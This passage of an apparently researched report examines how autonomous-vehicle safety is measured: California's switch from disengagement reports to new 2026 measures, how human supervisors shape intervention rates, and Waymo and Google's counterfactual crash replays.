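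Larger differences could come from the counting rule. Apple reported about 870 disengagements per 1,000 miles for 2018, or almost one per mile. Partway through that year, it began counting only what it called "important" disengagements. Under that rule, it reported 28 in 56,135 miles, or one per 2,005 miles.

Companies also chose how to describe the causes of disengagements. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, complained that companies gave reasons such as "unwanted maneuver" and "perception discrepancies" in their 2017 reports. An unwanted maneuver could be a hesitant lane change or a swerve toward a cyclist. The DMV demanded more detail, and eight companies filed supplements.

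Companies also had different takeover policies. A cautious company might tell its drivers to take over near every school, while another might let the car continue unless a collision seemed likely. With identical software, the cautious company would report more disengagements if it gave safety as the reason. A company that cared about its ranking therefore had an incentive to discourage takeovers and to test on easy roads, even though the hardest streets are often the most useful for finding faults.

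The old reports still had merit. Companies had to file them every year, even when the results were embarrassing, and anyone could read them. They could show a large trend within one company if its roads and counting rules stayed roughly the same. They also gave independent researchers data that few companies would have released voluntarily. SFMTA (2025), San Francisco's transportation agency, praised the DMV's "historic leadership" in making such data public and worried that the new rules would move away from it.

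### How the DMV came to drop the measure

The DMV published its first draft of new rules in August 2024 and a formal proposal in April 2025. Companies objected to expanded disengagement reporting and asked to report system failures instead. The department accepted the change that December in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025), agreeing that the old requirement could lead companies to report many routine events with no bearing on safety.

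SVLG, a Silicon Valley business group, welcomed the shift but objected to the overall increase in reporting. In January 2026, the California DMV proposed a later start for the test data (*DMV Opens Second 15-Day Public Comment Period on Autonomous Heavy- and Light-Duty*, 2026). It adopted the final rules three months later.

The rules may still change. According to Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at Covington, the California Teamsters union has promised to challenge them in court, and leading state and federal politicians have promised to overturn them.

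### The six replacement measures

The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) presents the new data as part of a broader overhaul that also lets companies test heavy trucks and requires a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* for testing and a companion order for deployment give the details of the reporting.

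| Measure | Testing permits | Deployment permits | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures leading to a takeover | With a driver, monthly | Level 3, quarterly | August 26 (testing); third quarter (deployment) |
| Vehicle immobilizations | Driverless, monthly | Levels 4 and 5, quarterly | August 26; third quarter |
| Hard braking | Both kinds, monthly | No regular report | August 26 |
| Miles traveled | Both kinds, monthly | All, quarterly | August 26; third quarter |
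| Crashes | Both kinds, by federal deadlines | All, by federal deadlines | April 28 |
| Police notices | Both kinds, within 72 hours | All, within 72 hours | July 1 |

If the rules took effect on the day they were adopted, April 28, 2026, the 120-day delay allowed for testing runs until August 26, and the first full calendar quarter for deployed cars began on July 1.

Monthly reporting is clearly faster. Under the old rules, a disengagement in December 2024 became public only in February 2026. The new rules also cover commercial service, which the old reports missed. But they still apply only to Levels 3 to 5, so they don't cover takeovers from FSD (Supervised). However, the DMV doesn't have to accept a company's own label for its system. It may consider demonstrations, other agencies' reports and media coverage when deciding whether a car falls under the rules.

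### System failures

A reportable failure is a malfunction, in the driving system or elsewhere in the car, that leaves the automation unable to do its share of the driving reliably "on a sustained basis". A malfunction counts even if it only degrades performance. During testing, the company must report each time such a failure led the test driver to take over. For deployed Level 3 cars, it must report each time one led the person on standby to take over.

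Pony.ai also tested in California. In October 2021, a rounding error in a diagnostic check caused the software in one of its cars to shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. If a test driver caught a similar shutdown in time to prevent a crash, the company would now have to report it.

Test reports must include the time, the location and a description of the cause that a nontechnical reader can understand. Companies must also report failures regardless of what simulations predict would have happened, including takeovers where the car avoided a crash by itself in a later simulation.

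SFMTA considered the new term "entirely subjective" and possibly worse than the old one, though it did not oppose replacing disengagements. A failed sensor is easy to classify, but it is less clear whether software has malfunctioned when all its components work and it misjudges the speed of an approaching bicycle.

### Immobilizations and the San Francisco power cut

For driverless cars, the main new measure is the immobilization. Under the definition the Assembly committee quotes, a car is immobilized when it has stopped in an active travel lane on a public road, cannot continue driving, and needs someone to retrieve it or to drive it, either at the scene or remotely. The company reports how long the car was stopped, how people tried to move it, and whether it blocked emergency vehicles or stood on rail tracks.

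The committee cites the power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, to show why such data is needed. Traffic signals went dark, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and on one call the dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company take its cars off the streets.

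Many of those stops might not count as immobilizations under the new rule, because a car that blocks a junction for 20 minutes and then drives on may not have needed anyone to retrieve or drive it. The committee reports that the cars eventually completed their trips and returned to their depot, and that Waymo has since updated them to handle dark signals better.

SFMTA had pointed out this weakness two days before the power cut, warning that a car could wait 10, 20 or 30 minutes for remote help without its operator considering it unable to continue. The agency also objected to the word "active", asking whether the pavement in front of a fire station is an active lane when no fire engine is using it, but the DMV kept the word.

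The reporting form suggests a broader reading of the definition, because one of its options for how the car left the lane is a command from a remote assistant, in which case nobody drove it. If companies interpret the definition differently, their immobilization counts will have the same problem as their disengagement counts.

### Hard braking

Companies must report braking by the driving system if three conditions hold:

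- the car slows by at least 3 meters per second, or 6.7 mph
- it decelerates at more than 5 meters per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, for at least 0.5 seconds
- the posted speed limit is 35 mph or higher

Braking at exactly 5 meters per second squared for half a second slows a car by only 2.5 meters per second. To reach the required drop of 3 meters per second, the car would have to brake at 6 meters per second squared for half a second, or at slightly above 5 for about 0.6 seconds.

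Hard braking is a surrogate measure, a frequent event used as a stand-in for rare crashes. The committee cites research that found 58% of the automated-car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions, which unnecessary braking can cause. Federal regulators investigated hard braking by Cruise's cars and closed the investigation in August 2024 after a software recall.

But braking hard can be the right response when another driver runs a red light. SFMTA supported the measure but noted that the same event can reflect excellent driving or a failure to anticipate danger. The reports give the type of object the system detected, its distance and the closing speed, which should help distinguish the two. For example, a system that brakes sharply with no recognized object ahead has probably made a mistake.

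The 35 mph threshold creates a larger gap in the reports. According to SFMTA, San Francisco has virtually no roads other than freeways with speed limits of 35 mph or more, although more automated driving has taken place there than anywhere else in California. A test car that brakes from 25 mph to a stop for a child on a residential street produces no report. SFMTA asked the DMV to include braking for pedestrians and cyclists at any speed, because impacts below 35 mph can kill them.

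The DMV kept the threshold. It explained that unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads, and that a broader rule would bring in reports of many harmless maneuvers and mislead the public. This reasoning is sound for rear-end crashes, but the threshold excludes many of the places where pedestrians are most at risk.

### Miles, crashes and police notices

Mileage reports provide the denominator for a failure rate. Testing companies report miles driven in automated mode each month, separately for cars with and without a driver. The California DMV requires deployed fleets to report their miles each quarter. Neither group has to break down its mileage by type of road, and the DMV did not adopt SFMTA's request for separate totals by county and large city.

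As a result, the new data show where a test car failed but not where it drove its miles. Companies must give the coordinates of each failure to four decimal places, or within about 36 feet. An analyst could count the failures in San Francisco but could not calculate the city's failure rate or compare it with a suburb's, because the data don't show how far the cars drove in each place.

Companies must send the DMV the crash reports that federal regulators already require. California will keep requiring the same information if the federal order ends. The old state rules required crash reports only from companies with testing permits.

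Police can now issue a notice when they see an automated car apparently break a traffic law. The Assembly committee gives January 1, 2026, as the starting date, but the adopted regulation gives July 1. The notice carries no specific penalty, but the company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent.

The notices are valuable because someone outside the company makes the initial judgment. Their number will also depend on how many officers are watching and how much effort the form takes. SFMTA warned that the form relied too heavily on written narrative, which could discourage officers from using it. The agency also asked the DMV to collect citations from speed and red-light cameras, but the final rules do not require companies to report them.

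### What happens to a precautionary takeover

Suppose a test driver brakes to prevent a collision after the car begins to turn across a cyclist's path. Every sensor and computer is working, but the software has misjudged the gap. The company had to report this takeover under the old definition, because safe operation required it, but must report it under the new one only if the misjudgment was a malfunction that prevented reliable driving.

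Under the regulation's text, a company could reasonably classify a single bad decision as a failure or not. Degraded performance counts as a failure, and the listed causes include software issues and the actions of other road users. However, the words "on a sustained basis" suggest a continuing problem, and one bad decision might not qualify.

The rule is clearer for purely precautionary takeovers. The DMV's statement of reasons confirms that companies need not report a takeover "unless the driver did so in response to" a system failure. The old legal definition already excluded precautionary takeovers that safety did not require. But some companies did report cautious takeovers, and they can now leave such takeovers out of the public record.

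The other measures would not capture the event in the cyclist example. The braking rule covers braking by the driving system, not by the test driver. Immobilization reporting applies only to driverless cars, and a prevented collision produces no crash report. Unless a police officer saw the event, the only record of it might be a few more miles in the monthly total. The DMV can demand information about a particular incident only after learning that it occurred.

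The new rule removes a bad incentive. Companies no longer look worse because their test drivers act early, so they have less reason to tell drivers to wait. However, test drivers are also there to catch errors of judgment by working software, and companies may not count these as failures. Banerjee and colleagues attributed most early disengagements to perception and decision-making. A car could therefore have a low failure count because its equipment rarely breaks, yet still need frequent help.

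Outsiders may also see less of the data that companies do submit. The reporting sections require companies to send their figures to the DMV but do not require the DMV to publish them. Companies can redact confidential business information from data the department requests, and the public may have to ask for the redacted version under California's public records law.

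## How the human supervisor affects the intervention rate

An intervention rate depends on both the driving system and the person supervising it. Good software can have a high rate if its supervisor is nervous, and inattention can keep the rate low even when the software is bad. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) similarly argues that a credible safety case for FSD (Supervised) must evaluate the human and the automation together.

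### Two supervisors of the same system

Suppose a system makes one dangerous error per 1,000 miles. Supervisor A catches 95% of these errors and intervenes another five times per 1,000 miles as a precaution, when the car would have been fine. Supervisor B catches 60% and never intervenes as a precaution.

| Per 1,000 miles | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors caught | 0.95 | 0.6 |
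| Precautionary takeovers | 5 | 0 |
| All interventions | 5.95 | 0.6 |
| Dangerous errors left uncorrected | 0.05 | 0.4 |

A and B supervise identical cars. A intervenes once per 168 miles and B once per 1,667, about a tenth as often, but B leaves eight times as many dangerous errors uncorrected. Someone who saw only the intervention rates might wrongly conclude that B had a much better car.

The difference is even greater for long drives without an intervention. On the 2,732-mile route from Los Angeles to Myrtle Beach, B has a 19% chance of recording no interventions, while A's chance is about 1 in 11 million. If caught and missed errors occur independently, B's drives without an intervention will still average 1.1 uncorrected dangerous errors. Most of these may cause no harm because the road happens to be empty or another driver brakes.

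### Noticing danger and deciding to act

Signal detection theory describes how people distinguish real signals from harmless ones. In its terms, a supervisor's takeover is a hit if it responds to a dangerous error and a false alarm if nothing was wrong. Failing to take over when there is a dangerous error is a miss. An intervention log counts hits and false alarms together and leaves out misses.

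The theory also separates how well someone can recognize danger from how much evidence they want before acting. In the standard model, every moment gives the driver an impression of danger, which varies along a bell curve. Dangerous moments give stronger impressions on average, by a distance d, and the driver takes over whenever the impression exceeds a threshold c:

share of dangerous errors caught = Φ(d − c)

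share of harmless moments that cause a takeover = Φ(−c)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If a driver meets 1,000 moments per 1,000 miles that might prompt a takeover, and one of them is dangerous, supervisor A's results correspond to d = 4.22 and c = 2.58. If A keeps the same eyesight, attention and judgment but raises the threshold c from 2.58 to 3.97, A will catch 60% of the dangerous errors and make only about 0.04 precautionary takeovers per 1,000 miles, which almost exactly matches supervisor B's results.

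B may therefore be just as alert as A but more reluctant to act. A driver who judged every situation perfectly but looked away 40% of the time would have the same figures as B. The intervention rate doesn't show whether a driver is reluctant or inattentive, and the two problems need different remedies.

Training can raise or lower the threshold at which a supervisor intervenes. Tesla trains its European engineering operators to use FSD (Supervised) with as little human input as possible. It argues that measures such as hard braking then reflect the software's true performance, which is reasonable because the operators' own driving affects those measures less. But the same training would also lower an intervention count. If the crews on Tesla's fixed European routes were trained this way, ordinary owners would probably have intervened more often than those crews did.

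Other test drivers learn to act early. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, discuss a study by Chu and others of 26 safety drivers, who steered, braked or took over preemptively to cope with faulty algorithms and unpredictable behavior. These habits raise the intervention count and prevent anyone from seeing how the car would have handled the situation. The researcher Jack Stilgoe, whom Mukherjee and colleagues also cite, has warned that such workarounds can hide design flaws from manufacturers and regulators.

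A falling rate is ambiguous for the same reason. In the example, replacing A with B would cut the rate by 90% without any change to the software. Zhao and colleagues argue that companies can use the trend in disengagements per mile for planning but should not extrapolate it to support safety claims.

### How takeovers happen

Much of the research on takeovers comes from driving simulators, where the system alerts the driver to take over and researchers time the response. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) summarizes this work, including a meta-analysis of 129 studies which found that response time depends on urgency, the time available, the form of the alert and what else the driver is doing. Eriksson and Stanton reported takeover times of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in non-urgent situations. At 65 mph, a car travels about 180 feet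 in 1.9 seconds and nearly half a mile in 25.7 seconds.

The supervisor of a Level 2 system often gets no request to take over and has to notice the problem before reacting. Stephen Casner, a research psychologist, told Scientific American that a driver has about one second to react when something appears in front of the car. Reaction times in California's disengagement reports were even shorter, but they came from test drivers responding to an alert.

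Wang and Zhou also collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads, in cars fitted with software based on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. In about two-thirds of the cases, the manufacturer's system controlled the car and openpilot only recorded data. The researchers reviewed the video and excluded takeovers for turns, lane changes, red lights and similar planned maneuvers, which left 6,206.

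They found that danger often kept growing after the driver took over. They measured danger by time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision in the five seconds after the switch-off was below the lowest in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked or otherwise slowed the car, the danger eased only gradually. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

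A comfortable takeover and a barely successful one count equally in an intervention rate. Among 323 takeovers that reviewers labeled as rapid closing on a vehicle ahead, 40% had a time to collision below two seconds after the driver took over. If the driver had waited slightly longer in any of those cases, either the takeover would still have counted as one intervention or the car would have crashed.

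Wang and Zhou's data also suggest that drivers intervene partly because the car brakes differently from a person. The researchers modeled how people brake after taking over, then compared the model with the assisted driving beforehand. For example, if a car 30 meters behind another was closing at 5 meters per second when the model predicted 4.7, the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher. The comparison improved their takeover predictions only slightly, so the difference in braking is far from a full explanation. Still, a manufacturer might be able to reduce interventions by making the car brake more like a human, even if its rare dangerous errors remained.

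The study cannot show how often drivers should have taken over but did not. Its data include only events that began with a disengagement, so they omit cases where a driver failed to notice a danger and avoided harm by luck.

### Do drivers keep paying attention?

The best-known evidence that drivers stay vigilant comes from MIT. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, Lex Fridman and colleagues analyzed 18,928 disengagements of Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler driver-assistance system. They found 8,729 "tricky situations" and checked whether drivers had anticipated or responded to them in time. According to Rei's Slashdot summary, *MIT Study*, 90.6% of the responses were anticipatory, 4.5% were rapid and none were slow or missing. The researchers concluded that these drivers maintained "functional vigilance".

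However, the researchers started from disengagements, so they would not have examined cases where a driver missed a problem and left Autopilot on. Finding no missed responses is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* also objects that MIT recruited many of the Tesla owners through online forums and word of mouth, and screened and trained the people who borrowed its cars. It adds that Tesla enthusiasts who knew cameras were recording them may have been unusually careful.

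The drivers in the MIT study also had a lot of practice disengaging Autopilot. They drove 323,384 miles, 34.8% of them on Autopilot, and disengaged it about once every six miles that it was on. The researchers suggested that Autopilot's imperfections might have helped keep drivers vigilant, so their result may not apply to a system that goes hundreds of miles without needing an intervention.

Studies of where drivers look are less reassuring. In *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways looked down and at the center screen more often immediately after they turned Autopilot on, and hands-free driving increased by 32%. The change came too quickly to result from boredom after long monitoring. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* uses 290 non-critical disengagements, and InsideEVs reports that those drivers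 looked off the road more with Autopilot on. *Evaluating driver eye glance behavior and secondary task engagement* (Noble, Miles and colleagues, 2021) found that drivers looked away for longer with automation on than with it available but off.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, has worked with MIT to follow new users of partial automation over time. In an early trial, ten Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention after a month of using Pilot Assist as at the start (IIHS, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*).

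*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to 29 drivers in three groups. Each driver had a Volvo S90 for four weeks. Analysts used video to record when drivers handled phones, ate, groomed themselves or took both hands off the wheel on highways. All three groups did these things more when using Pilot Assist than when driving manually. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third was distracted from the start, for more than 30% of the time it used the system, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). That group had newer software, but the researchers had also recruited people who drove more on highways and given them a more positive introduction to the system, so the study can't show which of these differences explains the early distraction.

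In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) gave 14 people with no experience of partial automation a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The participants drove 12,161 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 reminders to pay attention, about one every three miles. From the first week to the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of reminders that escalated to stronger warnings fell by 64%. Drivers had learned to respond sooner, but they also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things around the reminders.

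Judged by the number of serious warnings, these drivers would have seemed to be becoming more attentive. Their cars inferred attention from force on the steering wheel, but in about half of the initial reminders with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel. Tesla now also uses a camera inside the car, so the reminder rates do not describe its current system. In 16 of the sequences, the car eventually locked the driver out of Autopilot. One person accounted for 12 of these lockouts, so supervisors can differ greatly even in a small group.

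Newer studies report similar findings. In the simulator experiment in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), people who trusted the automation more paid less attention to monitoring it. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) describes frequent yawning, slow blinking and partly closed eyes among people in a conditionally automated car, before a conversational agent tried to keep them alert. Conditional automation is Level 3, so this finding applies less directly to FSD (Supervised).

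These studies show that many people pay less attention when a system is driving. But none of them measured what share of a system's dangerous errors its supervisors caught, which is needed to estimate danger from an intervention rate.

### Why a better system can be harder to supervise

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation leaves people to monitor a machine and take over when it fails, a task that becomes harder as failures become rarer. Supervisors get less practice, and hours of uneventful driving give them little reason to keep watching.

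At the rate volunteers reported for FSD version 14, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year on the system would have to make about six critical interventions a year, without knowing in advance when they would be needed.

Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14 is so good it’s making me dangerously complacent* is by Fred Lambert, who has tested every version of Autopilot and FSD. Lambert reports becoming more complacent after a few weeks of often traveling hundreds of miles without intervening. The article also describes a crash in which Raffi Krikorian, a former head of Uber's self-driving division, could not recover in time when FSD failed in a turn. Two experts' experiences cannot show how common complacency is, but they suggest that it also affects drivers who understand the technology.

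Better software can still make the pair safer. If the system in the earlier example improves fivefold, to one dangerous error per 5,000 miles, and supervisor A still catches 95%, uncorrected errors fall from 0.05 to 0.01 per 1,000 miles. If A becomes complacent and catches only 75%, the figure returns to 0.05. At 60%, it rises to 0.08, which makes the pair more dangerous than before the software improved. The intervention rate falls in all three cases.

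### The Tempe crash

An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018, after its supervisor failed to intervene in time. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded its record of her earlier movements with each change, so it failed to predict her path. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting because the company was worried about false alarms.

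The operator, alone in the car, was looking down toward a phone that was streaming a television show. They looked up about a second before the impact and turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before it, which switched off automated driving. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

For almost all of those 5.6 seconds, the car needed help but there was no intervention because nobody was watching. The supervisor finally turned the wheel when the car was about a foot from Herzberg. A simple count of interventions would treat that turn the same as a takeover five seconds earlier that saved her life.

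The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the Uber crash or reduce its severity. It identified the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate oversight as a contributing factor. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. The company could review recordings of its operators but rarely did. An intervention rate could not have replaced those reviews, because an operator who is watching a phone can record zero interventions even when the car makes mistakes.

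### Tesla's evidence on attention

Tesla's European safety dossier presents evidence that FSD (Supervised) makes drivers less tired and no less attentive. Its fatigue data come from highways in North America in 2025:

| | Miles | Fatigue events | Events per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, with active safety features | 2,053,356 | 2,744 | 1.34 |
| FSD (Supervised) | 1,575,803 | 701 | 0.44 |

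The rate with FSD is one-third of the manual rate, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Steering and controlling speed for hours plausibly tires drivers. A driver-facing camera might also keep them alert by warning them when they look away.

The comparison has serious gaps, though. Tesla owners drove about 1.2 billion highway miles on FSD in roughly the first ten months of 2025, so the sample contains only about one in 765 of those miles. For manual driving, it contains about one in 5,600. Tesla does not explain how it chose these miles or how many drivers they came from. A few very sleepy drivers could account for many of the events, which would make Tesla's confidence interval too narrow.

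Drivers also chose when to use the system, and Tesla did not adjust the figures for time of day. People might prefer to drive manually late at night, which would make FSD look better. They might instead turn FSD on when they feel tired, in which case the figures would understate its benefit. Tesla's monitoring might also shift tired drivers from the FSD group to the manual group, because after a forced disengagement, any later signs of fatigue on the trip count against manual driving.

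Measurements of fatigue also depend on the sensor. Tesla detects fatigue with its driver-monitoring system and describes the related warning as a response to "fatigued driving patterns" seen by the cabin camera. It does not define a fatigue event precisely enough to show whether the detector works equally well in both modes. Even a perfect drowsiness detector would not measure supervision, because a driver can be awake but absorbed in something else.

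Tesla's second study covers 28,307 lane changes by its European engineering drivers, 16,013 of them with FSD. The monitoring system estimated where the driver was looking every tenth of a second during the five seconds before the car crossed the lane line. Tesla counted how often drivers made at least one relevant check:

| Lane change | Manual | FSD (Supervised) |
|---|---|---|
| To the left | 90.7% | 92.4% |
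| To the right | 81.4% | 91.8% |

Tesla calls this strong evidence against complacency, but a look at a side window, a mirror or the car's screen could count as a relevant check. A driver may look at the screen to see surrounding traffic, but also to read the map or change the music. The combined percentages therefore do not show that drivers checked their mirrors as often as in manual driving, although Tesla separately reports similar or greater use of the rearview mirror with FSD.

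The people in this study were also professionals whose job was to supervise the system, so they were more like Waymo's trained operators than ordinary owners. Tesla says that demonstration drives with untrained drivers gave consistent results, which it submitted to regulators in a separate document.

Tesla reports that ordinary owners made 513 million lane changes with FSD in North America over two months in late 2025. In 2.5% of them, or about 13 million, the car had issued an attention warning in the preceding seven seconds. Tesla describes this as rare, but no figure for manual driving is available for comparison. A lane change without a warning shows only that the driver met the monitoring system's criteria for attention.

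Tesla's evidence is a good reason not to assume that every FSD driver becomes drowsy or stops checking traffic. It does not directly contradict the IIHS findings, because they concern older systems, different sensors and other kinds of inattention. Neither Tesla's evidence nor the independent studies measure how many dangerous errors drivers catch.

### Streak counters and badges

Tesla's on-screen counter restarts after an intervention, which gives drivers a reason to take over less readily. CHIP Online's *Direksiyona dokunmadan 32 bin kilometre* (2026) reports criticism that the counter could encourage drivers to take unnecessary risks. Chuck Cook made a similar objection when the counter appeared, and Lambert argues that Tesla makes complacency worse by publicizing "zero intervention" streaks.

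Owners who like the counter see it as a record of progress. The car records the figure, so they don't have to rely on memory. The counter may also discourage unnecessary takeovers, such as correcting a slow but safe lane change. With fewer of these, the intervention rate would better measure the software's mistakes.

A driver trying to protect a streak might wait another half second in an ambiguous situation to see whether the car will brake. This is a greater risk than drivers knowingly accepting a crash, which few are likely to do. At 65 mph, the car travels 48 feet in that half second. Wang and Zhou's finding that the danger often keeps growing after a takeover suggests that even a short delay could matter.

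Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how the counter or the badges affect drivers. The concern is plausible, but so far it is based on reasoning and general knowledge about attention. Comparing intervention rates before and after Tesla introduced the counter would not isolate its effect, because Tesla released it with new software that might have needed fewer interventions anyway.

The badges offer a better test because Tesla awards them at fixed distances. If they discourage takeovers, drivers should intervene less often just before a badge, such as the one at 500 miles, and more often just after it. The software's performance should not change at those distances. An analyst would also need to check whether emergency braking and close calls became more common just before each badge. If they did, drivers were probably holding back from necessary takeovers as well as needless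 ones.

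## Replaying interventions in simulation to see whether a crash would have followed

To find out which takeovers prevented a crash, developers use counterfactual replay, a simulation of what would have happened had the supervisor not intervened.

### The steps of a replay

Schwall and colleagues explain Waymo's method with an example in which the car slowed needlessly near a crosswalk because of a pedestrian, and the operator cancelled the slowing. Waymo replays the event in simulation to determine whether the vehicle behind would have hit the car if the operator had not intervened.

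1. Engineers take the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration from just before the takeover, along with its sensor recordings.
2. They discard the operator's driving and let the driving software continue in simulation. The simulated car slows for the pedestrian.
3. They check whether the simulated car overlaps with the recorded path of any other road user. The vehicle behind never slowed in reality, because the operator sped up again, so the two may overlap.
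4. If they do, engineers replace the other road user's recorded path with a model of how a person would have reacted, including a response time and limits on braking and steering. The modeled driver sees the car ahead slowing and brakes.
5. If the two still touch, engineers estimate the severity from what the car hit or what hit it, the impact speed and the angle.

Waymo ran these replays with the software version that was in the car at the time. Testing newer software on the same events could have overstated its safety, because engineers had already used those events to improve it.

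### Google's 69 takeovers

According to Fortune (2016), Google's test drivers took control for safety reasons 69 times in the period covered by its first California report. Google replayed these events and found that the car would have made contact with something in 13 of them, including a traffic cone in two. Google's software would have been at fault in 10 of the 13, and another driver's reckless behavior would have caused the other three.

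Google's cars drove 424,331 miles in that period, which is enough to convert takeovers into an estimated contact rate:

69 takeovers ÷ 0.424 million miles = 163 takeovers per million miles

163 × 13/69 = 31 contacts per million miles, or one per 32,600 miles

This is how often the cars would have hit something without their supervisors, in addition to any contacts that happened anyway.

Of the 69 takeovers, 13 (18.8%) would have ended in contact, but that is too few events to estimate the share precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 30%, which gives 18 to 48 contacts per million miles, or one per 54,000 to one per 21,000 miles. This range leaves out chance variation in the number of takeovers. Treating the 13 contacts as a Poisson count accounts for both kinds of variation and widens the range to 16–52 contacts per million miles.

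Neither range accounts for simulation errors. If the replays had missed a third of the true contacts, the central estimate would rise from 31 to 46 per million miles.

### Waymo's 6.1 million miles

In 2020, Schwall and colleagues published a much larger set of replays from Waymo's supervised driving around Phoenix in 2019. They combined the replay results with every real contact, including one from the 65,000 driverless miles.

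| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated | Severe enough to set off an airbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian or cyclist runs into the stopped car | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Other vehicle reverses into the car | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Angled, at turns and crossings | 1 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 18 | 29 | 8 |

Two of the simulated contacts are worse versions of contacts that happened despite the takeover, so the operators prevented 27 entirely. Waymo expected no injury in 30 contacts, 14 actual and 16 simulated. The other 17 each carried at least a 10% chance of injury, but none reached the two higher severity classes.

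Nearly all the rear-end contacts actually happened, because an operator can do little to stop another driver from hitting the car from behind. Operators could often prevent angled collisions, so 14 of those 15 occurred only in simulation. Waymo's actual contacts were mostly other drivers bumping into its car at low speed, so counting only those would miss most of the dangerous cases.

Seven of the eight contacts in the airbag column come from supervised miles. Two of those seven actually happened, and the other five occurred only in simulation. The two alone suggest a rate of one airbag-level contact per 3 million miles, while all seven give one per 870,000 miles, with a 95% range from one per 420,000 to one per 2.2 million.

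By Waymo's own analysis, another road user broke a rule or made an error in all eight cases. That reflects well on the software, but a driverless car still has to handle other people's errors safely.

Waymo found no simulated contact in more than 99.9% of disengagements. The 29 simulated contacts therefore imply more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles. In its California filing for the same year, Waymo reported one every 13,219 miles. The roads were different, but most of the 60-fold gap presumably comes from California's narrower definition of a disengagement.

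The share of takeovers that end in simulated contact depends just as heavily on which takeovers are counted. It was 19% for Google's safety-related takeovers and less than 0.1% for all of Waymo's disengagements. Multiplying Google's share by Waymo's count would give more than 5,400 simulated contacts, while Waymo had 29.

### How Waymo uses replay now

Both sets of results describe old software, from 2015 and 2019, but Waymo has kept the method. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) presents replay as a way to predict how a system would perform without a driver before the driver is removed.

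*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) appears to be the newest published account. It lists 12 criteria that Waymo applies before approving a new release of its system. One is predicted collision risk, which combines actual and simulated collisions with near-collisions. Waymo calculates a rate per million miles for each level of severity and compares it with a human benchmark and earlier releases.

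Favarò and colleagues do not publish the thresholds or any results, so outsiders cannot see how close a release came to failing. They stress that no single criterion is sufficient. After a release, Waymo compares its predictions with what happens on the road. Its driverless crash record provides a check that was barely available in 2020.

### How other people would have reacted

The result of a replay can depend heavily on one assumption, as it did in the simulated head-on collision. Late at night, a vehicle was coming the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane. In the replay, the Waymo car brakes to a stop and the other vehicle hits it at 29 mph. Waymo assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or tired and would not have swerved. If the driver had swerved in time, the vehicles would not have collided.

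Waymo's 2020 models also produced only one reaction to each situation, although real drivers vary. Suppose ten takeovers each had a 30% chance of ending in a collision, depending on how alert the other driver was. Simulating a typical driver might produce no collisions, although the expected number is three. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that assigning probabilities to outcomes could improve the method.

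Some standard traffic models produce far too few collisions for this work. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) reports a simulation in which a lead car brakes and a modeled driver follows. A pilot run with the model's default settings produced no contacts because the follower kept very large gaps. Getting realistic behavior required varying the settings from timid to aggressive.

Waymo's procedure has another weakness. Engineers model another person's reaction only if the simulated car overlaps with that person's recorded path, but that path may itself be a response to the takeover. For example, a truck driver might stop merging because the operator braked and honked. In the replay, the truck still stops merging, even though the operator never brakes or honks. The simulated car passes safely, so the replay misses the collision that would have happened without the takeover.

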